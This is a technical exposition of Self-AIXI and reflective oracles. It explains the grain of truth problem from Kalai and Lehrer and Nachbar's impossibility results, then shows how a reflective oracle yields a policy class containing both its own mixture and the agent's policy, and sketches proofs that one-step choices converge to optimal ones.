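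A task with two moves shows how this can happen. Going left earns 0.45 immediately and nothing later. Going right earns nothing immediately, but a second right then earns 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. (These figures leave out the constant factor 1−γ.) P contains only "fair coin", so the agent values going right at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same as going left, and tosses a coin to break the tie. If it goes right, it always goes right again. Its policy is therefore "toss a coin, then go right", which is not in P.

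Suppose we now add this policy to the class with a weight of one half. Both policies give a first right the same probability, so going right leaves their weights unchanged, and the predicted probability of a second right rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Going right first is now worth 0.675, so the agent always does it, and the added policy no longer describes the agent.

In this task, the agent's policy stops changing after a second addition, "right both times". One addition is always enough if π_S is deterministic and the agent treats its present action as evidence about its later ones. Any other action would rule out π_S, so adding π_S leaves the values of those actions unchanged. It also cannot lower the value of the action π_S recommends, because following π_S is worth at least as much as following the old ζ. The agent therefore has no reason to change its policy.

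So the assumption that π_S is in P is easier to satisfy than it looks. But a class patched in this way suits only one prior. Different weights on the same policies can produce a different response, which may again be outside the class, and the agent may still fall short of the optimum. Wyeth and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their class must contain all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for every reasonable prior over the class. This is a fixed-point condition because P determines which beliefs are possible, those beliefs determine the responses, and every response must already be in P.

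Other agents make the condition harder to satisfy. When an agent predicts itself, a better forecast of π_S only makes the actions of π_S look better, but an opponent may profit from taking actions that are unlikely under the forecast.

### Why computable policies are not enough

The natural candidate for P is the class of all computable policies, by analogy with AIXI's class of all computable environments. Catt and colleagues remark that ζ would then be powerful enough to represent both policy evaluation and policy improvement within itself. But the assumption is about the policies in P, which are all less powerful than ζ.

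The proof is a diagonal argument, a computable version of Nachbar's contrary player. Suppose a program could compute ζ to any desired accuracy. Then a second program could compute ζ's forecast of its next action to within 0.1 and take whichever of two actions appears less likely. ζ gives that action a probability of at most 0.6. This second program is a computable policy, so ζ has to dominate it. But ζ gives the program's first n actions a joint probability of at most 0.6^n, which tends to zero. This contradicts dominance, so no program can compute ζ.

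The best response to ζ, a mixture over all computable policies, can also be uncomputable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Let ζ be the second player's belief about the first, and suppose the second player cares only about the current round. The second player's best response is to show the side to which ζ assigns lower probability. If a program could compute this response, the first player could run the same program and always show that side too. The first player's policy would then be computable, so ζ would have to dominate it. But ζ cannot dominate a policy that always makes the move to which ζ assigns lower probability, so no such program exists.

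*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far such responses are from being computable. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Anything harder requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a given program will ever stop.

If the agent knows its environment and the environment is computable, a policy within ε of optimal is computable and an exactly optimal one is limit-computable. If AIXI's mixture replaces the known environment and the Bellman equations define values, a policy within ε of optimal is limit-computable but not computable. For an exactly optimal policy, the proven upper bound is one level above limit-computable.

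Exact optimality is harder because of ties. If two actions are equally good, the agent can take either, but it has to find out whether they are equally good. Comparing their values to more and more decimal places will eventually reveal any difference, but it can never confirm that there is none.

Giving every policy more computing power does not solve this. If every policy in P can consult a halting oracle, then a program with the same oracle can compute any forecast those policies can compute and act against it, so the members of the enlarged class still cannot compute a mixture that dominates it. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as similarly beyond what the environments in its class can compute, so the process that generates its history is outside its own hypothesis class.

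Some much smaller classes do contain their own mixture, such as one cited by Catt and colleagues that is made up of simple measures computable in polynomial time. But such a class need not contain the best response to its mixture. In the two-move task, for example, the class had only one member, which was its own mixture but not the best response to it. The class that eventually worked lies strictly between the computable and the limit-computable policies, and its programs share an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

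### Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth problem

Game theorists faced this difficulty three decades before Self-AIXI. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and chooses a strategy that maximises its expected payoff under those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose, Bayesian updating eventually gives them accurate forecasts of future play, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

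Beliefs are compatible here if they meet the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, so they don't rule out anything that the true strategies might produce. The players' beliefs meet this condition if they contain a grain of truth, which means that each player gives positive prior probability, however small, to the strategies the others really follow. The players don't have to start with similar beliefs or know one another's payoffs.

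But the other players actually follow best responses to their own beliefs about everyone else. If all the players' beliefs are distributed over a class P, then P must contain the best responses to such beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class that meets this condition.

Kalai and Lehrer give a small example of a class that works, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), the conference paper that Wyeth and colleagues later extended, presents it with payoffs of 3/4 each if both players cooperate, 1/4 each if both defect, and 1 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The class contains one "grim trigger" strategy for each round t, which cooperates until round t and then defects forever, or starts defecting forever sooner if the opponent defects. The class also includes t = ∞, the strategy that never defects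 first.

The best response to any belief over this class is in the class. After either player defects, every strategy in the class defects from then on, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. Before any defection, both players have always cooperated, so histories differ only in length. A player therefore only chooses when to defect first, and the class has a strategy for every choice.

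Suppose γ = 0.9 and the opponent will certainly cooperate in this round, then either defect from the next round on or keep cooperating for as long as the player does. Defecting now is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. Continuing to cooperate is worth 0.75 if the opponent keeps cooperating and 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2775 if it defects from the next round on. The player should therefore keep cooperating unless it is about 90 per cent sure that the opponent is about to defect. The players' strategies vary with their priors but are always grim triggers. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or, after some round, defecting forever.

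This success is fragile, because adding tit-for-tat to the class destroys the grain of truth, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Consider a player who has just defected for the first time against a cooperating opponent. A grim trigger would defect forever, for a value of 0.25. The player could instead cooperate for two rounds to see whether the opponent forgives. This is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025 if it is a grim trigger. The test is therefore better than permanent defection if the player gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 10 per cent. No grim trigger makes this test, and neither does tit-for-tat, which would defect in the second of the two rounds. One could add the testing strategy to the class, but then the players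 would have to respond to it too.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Nachbar asked whether players could get a grain of truth merely by being open-minded. In his model, each player has a set of "conventional" strategies and slightly prefers them to the rest. He wants the players to learn to predict the path of play whenever everyone uses conventional strategies, and he wants each player to have a conventional best response. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then imply that the players reach an equilibrium.

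To avoid assuming the answer, he requires the sets of conventional strategies to be neutral. They must not depend on the payoffs, and they must treat players and actions symmetrically. A set that contains a strategy must also contain its trivial variants, such as one that swaps two actions. Giving a player more actions must not shrink the set. For each randomising strategy in the set, there must also be a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising strategy might take. Most familiar classes are neutral, including strategies that remember only the last few rounds and strategies that a finite program can carry out.

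His theorem covers discounted repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs satisfy both requirements for both players. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, this is true however patient the players are.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a deterministic conventional strategy s is a best response to Player 1's beliefs. Player 2 has a strategy that beats s in every round by working out what s will do and showing the winning side. This strategy is a trivial variant of s, so it is conventional by neutrality. If Player 1 could learn to predict this opponent while playing s, it would foresee losing every round from then on. Then s would not be a best response, because Player 1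 could guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin. So either Player 1 cannot learn to predict this conventional opponent, or s was not optimal.

Randomising doesn't get around this. If a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomising one might take, and by neutrality, at least one of these is in the set.

If a class is defined by a limit on complexity, the best response therefore exceeds that limit. A player who believes that the opponent remembers only five rounds needs more than five rounds of memory, because it has to use the entire record to work out which five-round strategy it faces. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Nachbar (1997) concludes more starkly that, with neutral beliefs, each player in many such games chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain it would not play. The grim triggers are an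 exception because defection is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They are also not neutral, since a class that treated actions symmetrically would also contain strategies that punish cooperation.

The later paper *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005, circulated in 2003) generalises the theorem to show that, for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy learnability, consistency and a diversity condition together. According to Wyeth and colleagues' summary of the two papers, the impossibility also depends on purity, a stricter version of the requirement about deterministic strategies. Purity requires that, for some fixed ε > 0, every randomising policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives a probability above ε. The class built with a reflective oracle violates purity.

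Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility result in 2001. In their setup, as Wyeth and colleagues describe it, a small random number drawn from a continuous distribution is added to each payoff. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected values. If matching on heads pays 1.01 and matching on tails pays 1, the player who wants to match is indifferent only when it believes the opponent will play heads with probability exactly 1/2.01. With continuously distributed payoffs, such ties have probability zero, so the players don't randomise. A deterministic player whom the opponent has learned to predict will lose every round, and will stop playing that way if it can predict the opponent in turn. So, for almost all values of the perturbations, the players fail to learn to predict each other and don't converge to an equilibrium.

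This argument requires payoffs that can be arbitrary real numbers, whereas Wyeth and colleagues allow only countably many possibilities, and their oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. Still, Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's had made the grain of truth look hard or impossible to obtain. Wyeth and colleagues count 22 years from Kalai and Lehrer's paper to the discovery of the first non-trivial class.

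Nachbar's requirement that players be able to learn every strategy in the set may also be stronger than necessary. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play be learnable. This weaker requirement can be met without contradiction in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices. A self-predicting agent is in a similar position, since it gains nothing by acting against its own predictions, and ζ only has to learn the policy that the agent actually follows.

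## Building the beliefs with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle blocks the diagonal arguments against computable policies by answering at random where either definite answer would be false. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). According to Wyeth and colleagues, they applied it only to games played once. A year later, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* used such an oracle to build a class with a grain of truth for agents with two actions. Wyeth and colleagues extended the oracle to any finite set of actions, constructed the policy class explicitly, and proved that it contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

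### A device that answers questions about itself

The programs in this construction can toss fair coins and consult the oracle. Given a history h, a program T outputs action a with probability T(a | h). These probabilities may sum to less than 1, because T may run forever or output something that is not an action.

A query to the oracle consists of a program T, a history h, an action a and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The question is whether T outputs a after h with probability greater than p, and the oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since T may query the same oracle, the answers can affect the probabilities being queried.

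The oracle is reflective if, for every program T and history h, there is a threshold q_a for each action a that meets three conditions:

- The thresholds for the different actions sum to 1.
- Each q_a is at least T(a | h).
- The oracle answers 1 whenever p < q_a and 0 whenever p > q_a.

When p equals q_a, the oracle may return either answer, or randomize between them with some fixed probability. It randomizes again each time a program repeats the query.

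If T always outputs an action, its action probabilities already sum to 1, so each threshold must equal the true probability. For a program that goes left with probability 0.7, the oracle answers 1 at p = 0.69 and 0 at p = 0.71. Its answer is unconstrained only at p = 0.7.

That small freedom is enough to handle a contrary program D, which queries the oracle about whether D's own probability of going left is greater than 1/2. D goes right if the oracle returns 1 and left if it returns 0. (D can refer to itself in the query because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a programmer give any program access to its own source code.) Let r be the probability that the oracle returns 1. D then goes left with probability 1 − r, and since D always acts, the threshold for left is q = 1 − r.

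If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, so D would always go right and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, so D would always go left and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q and r must both be 1/2. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If D asked about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give q = 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3.

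Some programs constrain the oracle's answers less. Suppose a conforming program asks the same question as D but goes left on 1 and right on 0. Its threshold for left is r, so r can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1. One reflective oracle may always answer 1 to this query, and another may always answer 0. There are many reflective oracles. We fix one, and everything below holds whichever one we choose.

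Wyeth and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these conditions for every program at once, using a fixed-point argument that generalises the original one. The argument uses an infinite table that lists, for every query, the probability of the answer 1 and, for every program at every stage of its computation, a probability for each action. From any such table we can derive revised tables by looking one computation step ahead. If a program is about to toss a coin, its revised action probabilities are the average of the old ones for its two possible next states. If it is about to query the oracle, the average is weighted by the old answer probability. The revised answer to a query is 1 if the query's threshold is below the corresponding old action probability and 0 if it is above.

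A table that counts as a revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires the set of permitted revisions to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted revisions is also permitted. The set is convex because the oracle may give any value from 0 to 1 at exact equality. Without this freedom, the answer about D would jump from 0 to 1 as D's probability of going left passed 1/2, skipping the only consistent value.

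### Turning every program into a policy

A mixture over a class of policies needs a list of those policies, so that a program can go through them and assign each a weight. Programs are easy to list because each is a finite string of symbols. But many fail to output an action after some histories, and no program can identify exactly those that never fail.

The oracle makes this sorting unnecessary, because its thresholds sum to 1 whether or not the program halts. Suppose a program goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle's threshold for left is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and its threshold for right is 1 minus that. The completion of T, written π_T, is the policy that takes each action a with probability q_a. If T always acts, π_T is the same as T's own behaviour. Otherwise, the oracle divides the probability that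 T runs forever among the actions.

A program can find a threshold q_a by binary search. It asks about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the interval that contains q_a, so ten queries locate it to within 1/1024. If a query has p = q_a, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to q_a because q_a is an endpoint of both halves. The search never runs T, so it works even when T would never halt.

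A program can also choose actions using these thresholds as probabilities. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per action, each as long as that action's threshold. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 one binary digit at a time, refining its estimates of the segments' endpoints as it goes. When the number definitely lies within one segment, which happens after finitely many steps with probability 1, the program stops and takes that segment's action. So the completion of any program is the behaviour of some program that uses the oracle and always acts.

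Let P be the set of policies π_T for all programs T. Listing the programs also lists P, with harmless repetitions. P contains every policy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. This includes every computable policy, because a program need not use the oracle.

The 2016 definition was looser because it let the oracle randomise anywhere in the range left open by a program that may not halt. A binary search could therefore end at different points on different runs, and the completion was the average result. Wyeth and colleagues require a single threshold, partly because the looser definition doesn't extend easily to more than two actions.

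### A mixture inside its own class

The next step is to find a policy ζ that is in P and dominates every member of P. If a program can compute the prior weights and they sum to 1, an ordinary Bayesian mixture will do. For example, the weights could be 1/2 for the first program on the list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The programs after the twentieth then have a combined weight of less than one in a million. With the oracle's help, a program can estimate the mixture's forecast to any desired accuracy by including enough terms, and then act on that forecast, so the mixture is itself a policy in P.

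Meulemans and colleagues point out that a simple prior like this is enough if we only want the forecasts to converge to the truth. AIXI's prior is more difficult because its weights sum to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below, as it discovers shorter descriptions.

With such weights, a program can't reliably act on the usual formula for a forecast. Let π[h] be the probability that a policy π gives to the actions in h when it sees the percepts in h. The mixture's forecast of action a is the weighted sum of π_T[h] π_T(a | h) over all programs, divided by the weighted sum of π_T[h]. As the estimated weights rise, both sums rise, so the ratio can go up or down. A program can give an action a larger segment of the interval as its lower bounds improve, but it can't take a segment back, because it may already have acted on it.

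Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that divides by a different number. Call the program Z. (They call it Q, which here stands for action values.) Given a history h, Z does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code.
2. It estimates π_Z[h], the probability that its own completion gave to the actions so far, by binary search with the oracle.
3. It raises its lower bounds on the expression below by including more programs and better estimates of the weights, and it outputs each action a with the resulting probability.

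Z(a | h) = (1 / π_Z[h]) Σ_T ω(T) π_T[h] π_T(a | h)

The completion π_Z has definite probabilities that a program can estimate from both above and below. The program can therefore estimate the denominator from above, so its estimates of the whole expression only rise towards the final value. The oracle distributes any leftover probability, which is the probability that Z runs forever, as usual. The mixture policy ζ is then π_Z, which is in P because P contains the completion of every program.

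In step 2, Z queries the oracle about its own completed behaviour on earlier, shorter histories, multiplies those probabilities together and divides by the product. This isn't circular, because Z never runs itself. The sum in step 3 includes Z's completion after the present history, along with every program that queries the oracle about that completion. These values are also well defined, because the oracle is consistent for all programs at once.

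Dominance now takes one line. For any history h, next action a and program T,

ζ[ha] = ζ[h] ζ(a | h) ≥ ζ[h] Z(a | h) = Σ_T′ ω(T′) π_T′[h] π_T′(a | h) ≥ ω(T) π_T[ha]

The first inequality holds because completing a program never lowers the probability of an action. In the next step, the ζ[h] in front cancels the equal denominator π_Z[h]. The last inequality drops all but one of the non-negative terms. So ζ gives every history at least ω(T) times the probability that π_T gives it, whatever its length. The same inequality one step earlier ensures that Z's action probabilities never sum to more than 1. This is Theorem 20 in the paper by Wyeth and colleagues.

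We can check the arithmetic with two policies, "always left" and "fair coin", each with a weight of 0.4, leaving 0.2 missing. On the first step, Z goes left with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, goes right with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. Suppose the oracle completes this to 0.7 and 0.3. After a first left, Z's probability of another left is (0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25) / 0.7 = 0.714. The probability that ζ gives to two lefts in a row is therefore at least 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.5. This equals the weighted sum of the two policies' probabilities for two lefts, 0.4 + 0.1, even though the oracle's choice of 0.7 was arbitrary.

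A program built to contradict ζ's forecasts cannot defeat it. Let C be a program that queries the oracle on whether ζ gives left a probability above 1/2, then goes right if the answer is 1 and left if it is 0. C always acts and uses only the oracle, so it is in P and ζ must dominate it. Whenever ζ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, C is certain to take the action with the lower forecast probability, which adds at least ln 2 nats to ζ's prediction error. But ζ's total expected error about C is at most ln(1/ω(C)). If C has a weight of 2^−100, this happens on at most 100 steps on average. On all other steps, ζ's forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that make C approach a fair coin.

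### Choosing between actions that may be equally good

Self-AIXI has to find an action with the highest value Q^ζ_ξ(h, a). We assume for now that a program with the oracle can estimate the forecasts of both ξ and ζ. It can then estimate the action values by summing over all possible futures up to some number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the steps after the 88th contribute less than 0.0001 to any value. Summing over longer futures makes the estimates as accurate as needed.

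Accurate estimates of the actions' values are not enough to choose an action, because a program that refines its estimates until it can tell two values apart will run forever if they are exactly equal. It could stop at some fixed accuracy, but then it would sometimes take a slightly worse action.

The proof of Theorem 18 by Wyeth and colleagues uses the oracle to avoid this. For two actions, left and right, the agent writes a comparison program that goes left with probability

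½ + ½ (Q^ζ_ξ(h, left) − Q^ζ_ξ(h, right))

Both values are between 0 and 1, so this is a valid probability, and a program can act on it because the program can estimate it. The agent asks the oracle once whether this probability is greater than 1/2, without running the comparison program itself. It goes left if the answer is 1 and right if the answer is 0.

For example, the agent in the first section at one point valued right at 0.55 and left at 0.45. The comparison program would go left with probability 0.45, so the oracle would answer 0 and the agent would go right. If left were better by only a billionth, the probability would be just above 1/2 and the oracle would answer 1 with certainty. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could give either answer, but both actions would be optimal, so the agent can always act without finding out whether there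 was a tie. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best action so far with each remaining one, so five actions take four queries.

An agent alone in its environment gets the same reward however it breaks an exact tie. In matching pennies, however, players randomise only if they face such a tie. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle can create one, because ζ includes programs that never halt and the oracle determines how their completions behave.

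Randomised answers also explain why the class violates Nachbar's purity condition. Suppose a policy queries the oracle at each step t about the t-th program on the list, and takes the action that program is less likely to take. If the t-th program is deterministic, the policy gives probability zero to the program's action at step t. Every deterministic policy in P therefore takes an action at some step that this policy is certain not to take.

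### The agent's policy is on the list

We can now write Self-AIXI as a program. Given a history h, it does the following:

1. It estimates the forecasts of ζ and ξ along every possible future, up to some number of steps.
2. It combines them into estimates of the action values, and adds more steps whenever it needs more accuracy.
3. It writes a comparison program for the first two actions, queries the oracle and keeps the better action.
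4. It does the same with each remaining action, then takes the one it has kept.

This program uses only coin tosses and the oracle, and it always acts, so its behaviour is a policy in P and ζ dominates it. We wrote the program after constructing ζ, but it was on the list of all programs from the start. If the prior favours short programs and this program's shortest description is 10,000 bits long, ζ's total expected error in predicting the agent's own actions is at most 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931 nats.

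The paper's first theorem of this kind, Theorem 30, assumes that M has a dominant member ξ whose forecasts an ordinary program can estimate without the oracle. For instance, M could contain every environment with finitely many states and rational transition probabilities, since a program can list these environments and compute a mixture of them. But M can't be the class of all environments with estimable forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues have no effective list of that class from which to build a mixture, and they concede that this makes the theorem less interesting.

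Theorem 31 removes the limitation by treating environments the same way as policies. Every program now also counts as an environment that outputs percepts, and the oracle completes its behaviour in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues use a single typed oracle because two separate oracles would not work easily, since each would have to answer questions about programs that consult the other. The typed oracle distinguishes actions from percepts and makes the thresholds for each type sum to 1 separately. The existence proof needs almost no change.

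The resulting class M contains every computable environment and has its own dominant member ξ. M also contains environments in which other agents use the same oracle, since a program can simulate those agents along with the rest of the world. The oracle can estimate ξ's forecasts, so the four steps work as before and π_S is again in P.

The Bayes-optimal policy π*_ξ is also in P, as we can show by replacing Q^ζ_ξ in the comparison program with the optimal value Q*_ξ. The nested maxima make the calculation enormous, but it is still finite for any fixed number of steps, and the later steps still contribute very little. So Theorem 18 applies to every environment whose forecasts are estimable with the oracle, whichever prior produced it. P therefore satisfies both versions of the policy condition, that it contains the agent's own policy and that it contains an optimal one. This does not by itself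 make π_S optimal, because the convergence theorem also assumes something about what happens off-policy.

Some summaries still list this construction as an open problem. The description comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who call the construction of a suitable class "still an open problem in the field". They are describing the problem as Catt and colleagues left it. They then say that reflective oracles solve it, as does a related oracle of their own, and they credit Wyeth and colleagues with a similar result in concurrent work. The two later papers are not fully independent checks of each other, since Meulemans and colleagues say they build their dominant mixture in a similar way to Wyeth and colleagues.

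### How a program can approach the oracle

The existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes a search whose results converge to one. Wyeth and colleagues later adapted the search to more than two actions.

The search numbers all possible queries. At stage k, a candidate assigns an answer probability, in multiples of 2^−k, to each of the first k queries. To test the candidate, the search runs the programs in those queries for k steps, using the candidate's answers when they consult the oracle. It treats a run as having no output if the run takes longer than k steps or makes a query outside the first k. It also reduces the probability of each answer slightly to allow for rounding. The results are lower bounds on how likely each program is to take each action. If a lower bound contradicts one of the candidate's answers,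 the search rejects the candidate. Otherwise it moves to stage k + 1, where it may change each earlier answer probability by at most 2^−(k+1). If no candidate at the next stage passes, the search backtracks.

Some reflective oracle exists, and its answers, suitably rounded, pass the test at every stage, so the search has an infinite path to find. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search can return to any given stage only finitely often. After the last return, the answers change by smaller and smaller amounts and converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

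If we use this oracle, Self-AIXI's policy is limit-computable. With two actions, its probability of going left is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to one particular query, and the search approximates that probability. The policy π*_ξ is also limit-computable. For the original AIXI, Leike and Hutter could show limit-computability only for a policy within ε of optimal.

Because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, the construction also does not rely on solving the halting problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs halt. If one could, it could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer probabilities instead of sampling a random answer. A program could then calculate the probability that the oracle answers that it will go left, and reliably do the opposite. No reflective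 oracle could give consistent answers about such a program. A similar argument shows that reflective oracles are not computable.

Limit-computability means that each answer eventually stops changing, but no general method can determine when it has, so we don't know when to stop the search. Even the answer to the first query might change after a million stages if the search has to backtrack that far. An agent that uses answers from an unfinished search follows a policy that may be quite different from π_S, and the theorems about π_S do not apply to that policy.

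### Which oracle, and who shares it

There are many reflective oracles, and P depends on which one we choose. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any program that never halts and any policy, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle completes the program to exactly that policy. It follows that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. No single oracle does this for every policy, because P is countable. P contains all computable policies whichever oracle we choose, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether all the possible versions of P have anything else in common.

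Meulemans and colleagues object that these arbitrary completions get the full weight of their programs in the mixture. A short program that never halts can have a large effect on early forecasts, although its completion has nothing to do with what the program computes. Their own oracle leaves such programs out of the mixture, but it requires all agents to share a prior and rules out planning over an infinite horizon. The objection concerns how natural the prior is more than its guarantees. They say the arbitrary completions are not a significant drawback for prediction when the true environment always produces a percept, since the error bound and the convergence of the forecasts still hold.

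The choice of oracle matters more when there are several agents. If each player uses ζ to forecast the others and plays a best response, that response is in P, so the others' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues use this to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for convergence in a known repeated game with computable payoffs. If the game is unknown, Bayes-optimal players may explore too little, so Wyeth and colleagues have the players use Thompson sampling instead. Each player repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. The probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response then tends to 1.

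All of this requires the players to consult the same oracle. The conforming program goes left if the oracle says it probably will. If one player's oracle always answers 1 to that query and the other's always answers 0, the players will make opposite forecasts about the same program, and each will be certain. Drivers choosing a side of the road face a similar problem, because either side works but they have to agree. A shared oracle settles all such questions in advance. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for separate players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or subagents within one mind.

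Self-AIXI uses one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the environment, which Wyeth and colleagues consider sensible. It does not need other agents to agree with it. The environment does not have to consult the oracle, as long as it is in M, which contains every computable environment. So the objection to a shared oracle is much weaker for a single self-predicting agent than for a game, unless the agent's environment contains other agents that rely on their own oracles.

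Computation is a problem in every setting. Even with the oracle, the agent has to sum over ever more programs and over futures whose number grows exponentially with their length. Without it, the agent would have to rely on the search, which grows just as badly. At stage ten, each answer probability is a multiple of 1/1024, so there are 1,025^10, or about 10^30, ways to answer the first ten queries. Ten queries are only enough to estimate, to within about a thousandth, the probability that one program takes one action after one history.

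## Proving that one-step choices converge to optimal ones

An agent that optimises only its present action can come to act as if it planned far ahead, because its self-model, ζ, learns from its choices. In the intuition Meulemans and colleagues describe, Self-AIXI at first picks the best action assuming that ζ will pick the later ones. Once ζ has learned to predict such choices, looking one step beyond ζ amounts to looking two steps ahead. Once ζ has learned to predict those choices too, it amounts to looking three steps ahead, and so on. If this never stopped, Self-AIXI would eventually plan as well as AIXI.

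The intuition is only safe where ζ has learned what the agent does, and ζ learns only from histories the agent produces. Catt and colleagues turn it into a proof by adding an assumption about the other histories, the sensible off-policy condition. Two quantities make the proof easier to follow:

G(h) = max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) − V^ζ_ξ(h)

Δ(h) = V*_ξ(h) − V^ζ_ξ(h)

The one-step gain G is the value the agent expects to add by choosing its present action itself and letting ζ choose the later ones. The shortfall Δ is the Bayes-optimal value minus the value of following ζ. The proof first shows that G shrinks to zero, then that a small G implies a small Δ. Self-AIXI does at least as well as ζ, so its shortfall is no larger than Δ.

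### The gain from one more step shrinks

Suppose again that the class contains "always left" and "fair coin", with equal weights and γ = 0.9, and that the agent knows left always gives a reward of 1 and right always gives 0. At the start, following ζ is worth 0.75. Going left raises the predicted probability of later lefts to 5/6, so that action is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.85, a gain of 0.10 over following ζ. After ten lefts, the gain has fallen to about 0.0003, because ζ already predicts another left with near certainty.

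Lemma 14, the general version, assumes that π_S is in P with some prior weight ω. Replacing π_S with ζ changes the probabilities of the actions but not those of the percepts, so dominance holds with the same constant ω in every environment, including ξ. By Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, the difference V^{π_S}_ξ − V^ζ_ξ, which is an upper bound on G, then tends to zero in expectation along the histories the agent produces.

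The merging theorem gives a limit but no rate, while a shorter argument gives both. V^ζ_ξ(h) is the average of the action values, weighted by ζ's probabilities, and the values lie between 0 and 1. G(h) therefore can't exceed the probability that ζ gives to actions other than the best one. If π_S is deterministic, that probability is 1 − p, where p is the probability ζ gives to the action the agent takes. By the earlier bound on total prediction error, the sum of −ln p over all steps is at most ln(1/ω). Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the gains over the agent's lifetime also add up to at most ln(1/ω).

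In the example, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the gains add up to about 0.29. For the Self-AIXI program of 10,000 bits in the previous section, the limit is 6,931, so the gain can exceed 0.01 on at most about 693,000 steps. If the agent randomises between equally good actions, the same limit holds on average.

### From a small gain to a small loss

A small gain means the agent can't do much better than ζ by changing one action. It could still do much better by changing several, if the first change only helps when the others follow. Lemma 15 uses the sensible off-policy condition to rule this out.

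Since V*_ξ(h) is the highest of the optimal action values, we can split the shortfall into two parts:

Δ(h) = G(h) + [ max_a Q*_ξ(h, a) − max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between the value of the best action when later choices are optimal and the value of the best action when ζ makes them. Each action brings the same immediate reward in both cases, so only the discounted future value differs. The bracket is therefore at most γ times the largest expected shortfall at the next step, taken over all actions. The agent may never take the action with the largest shortfall, and in that case Lemma 14 does not cover what ζ predicts after it.

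The sensible off-policy condition supplies the missing link. Let h′ be the history one step after h when the agent takes its own action. From some time t_0 onwards, the condition requires

E[ max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h a) Δ(h a e) ] ≤ (1+α) E[ Δ(h′) ]

for some α with 1+α < 1/γ. Both expectations are over the histories that π_S and ξ produce together. The left side is the average shortfall after the worst action, meaning the one that leaves ζ furthest below the optimum. The right side is the average shortfall after the action the agent takes, with a small allowance α.

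If the expected gain is below β from t_0 onwards, the two inequalities combine to give

E[Δ(h)] ≤ β + γ(1+α) E[Δ(h′)]

The shortfall now is at most β plus a fraction of the shortfall one step later. We can apply the same inequality to the later shortfall, then to the one after that, and so on. Each application adds another β multiplied by a further power of γ(1+α). What remains after n applications is at most (γ(1+α))^n, because no shortfall exceeds 1, and this tends to zero. The βs form a geometric series with the sum

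E[Δ(h)] ≤ β / (1 − γ(1+α))

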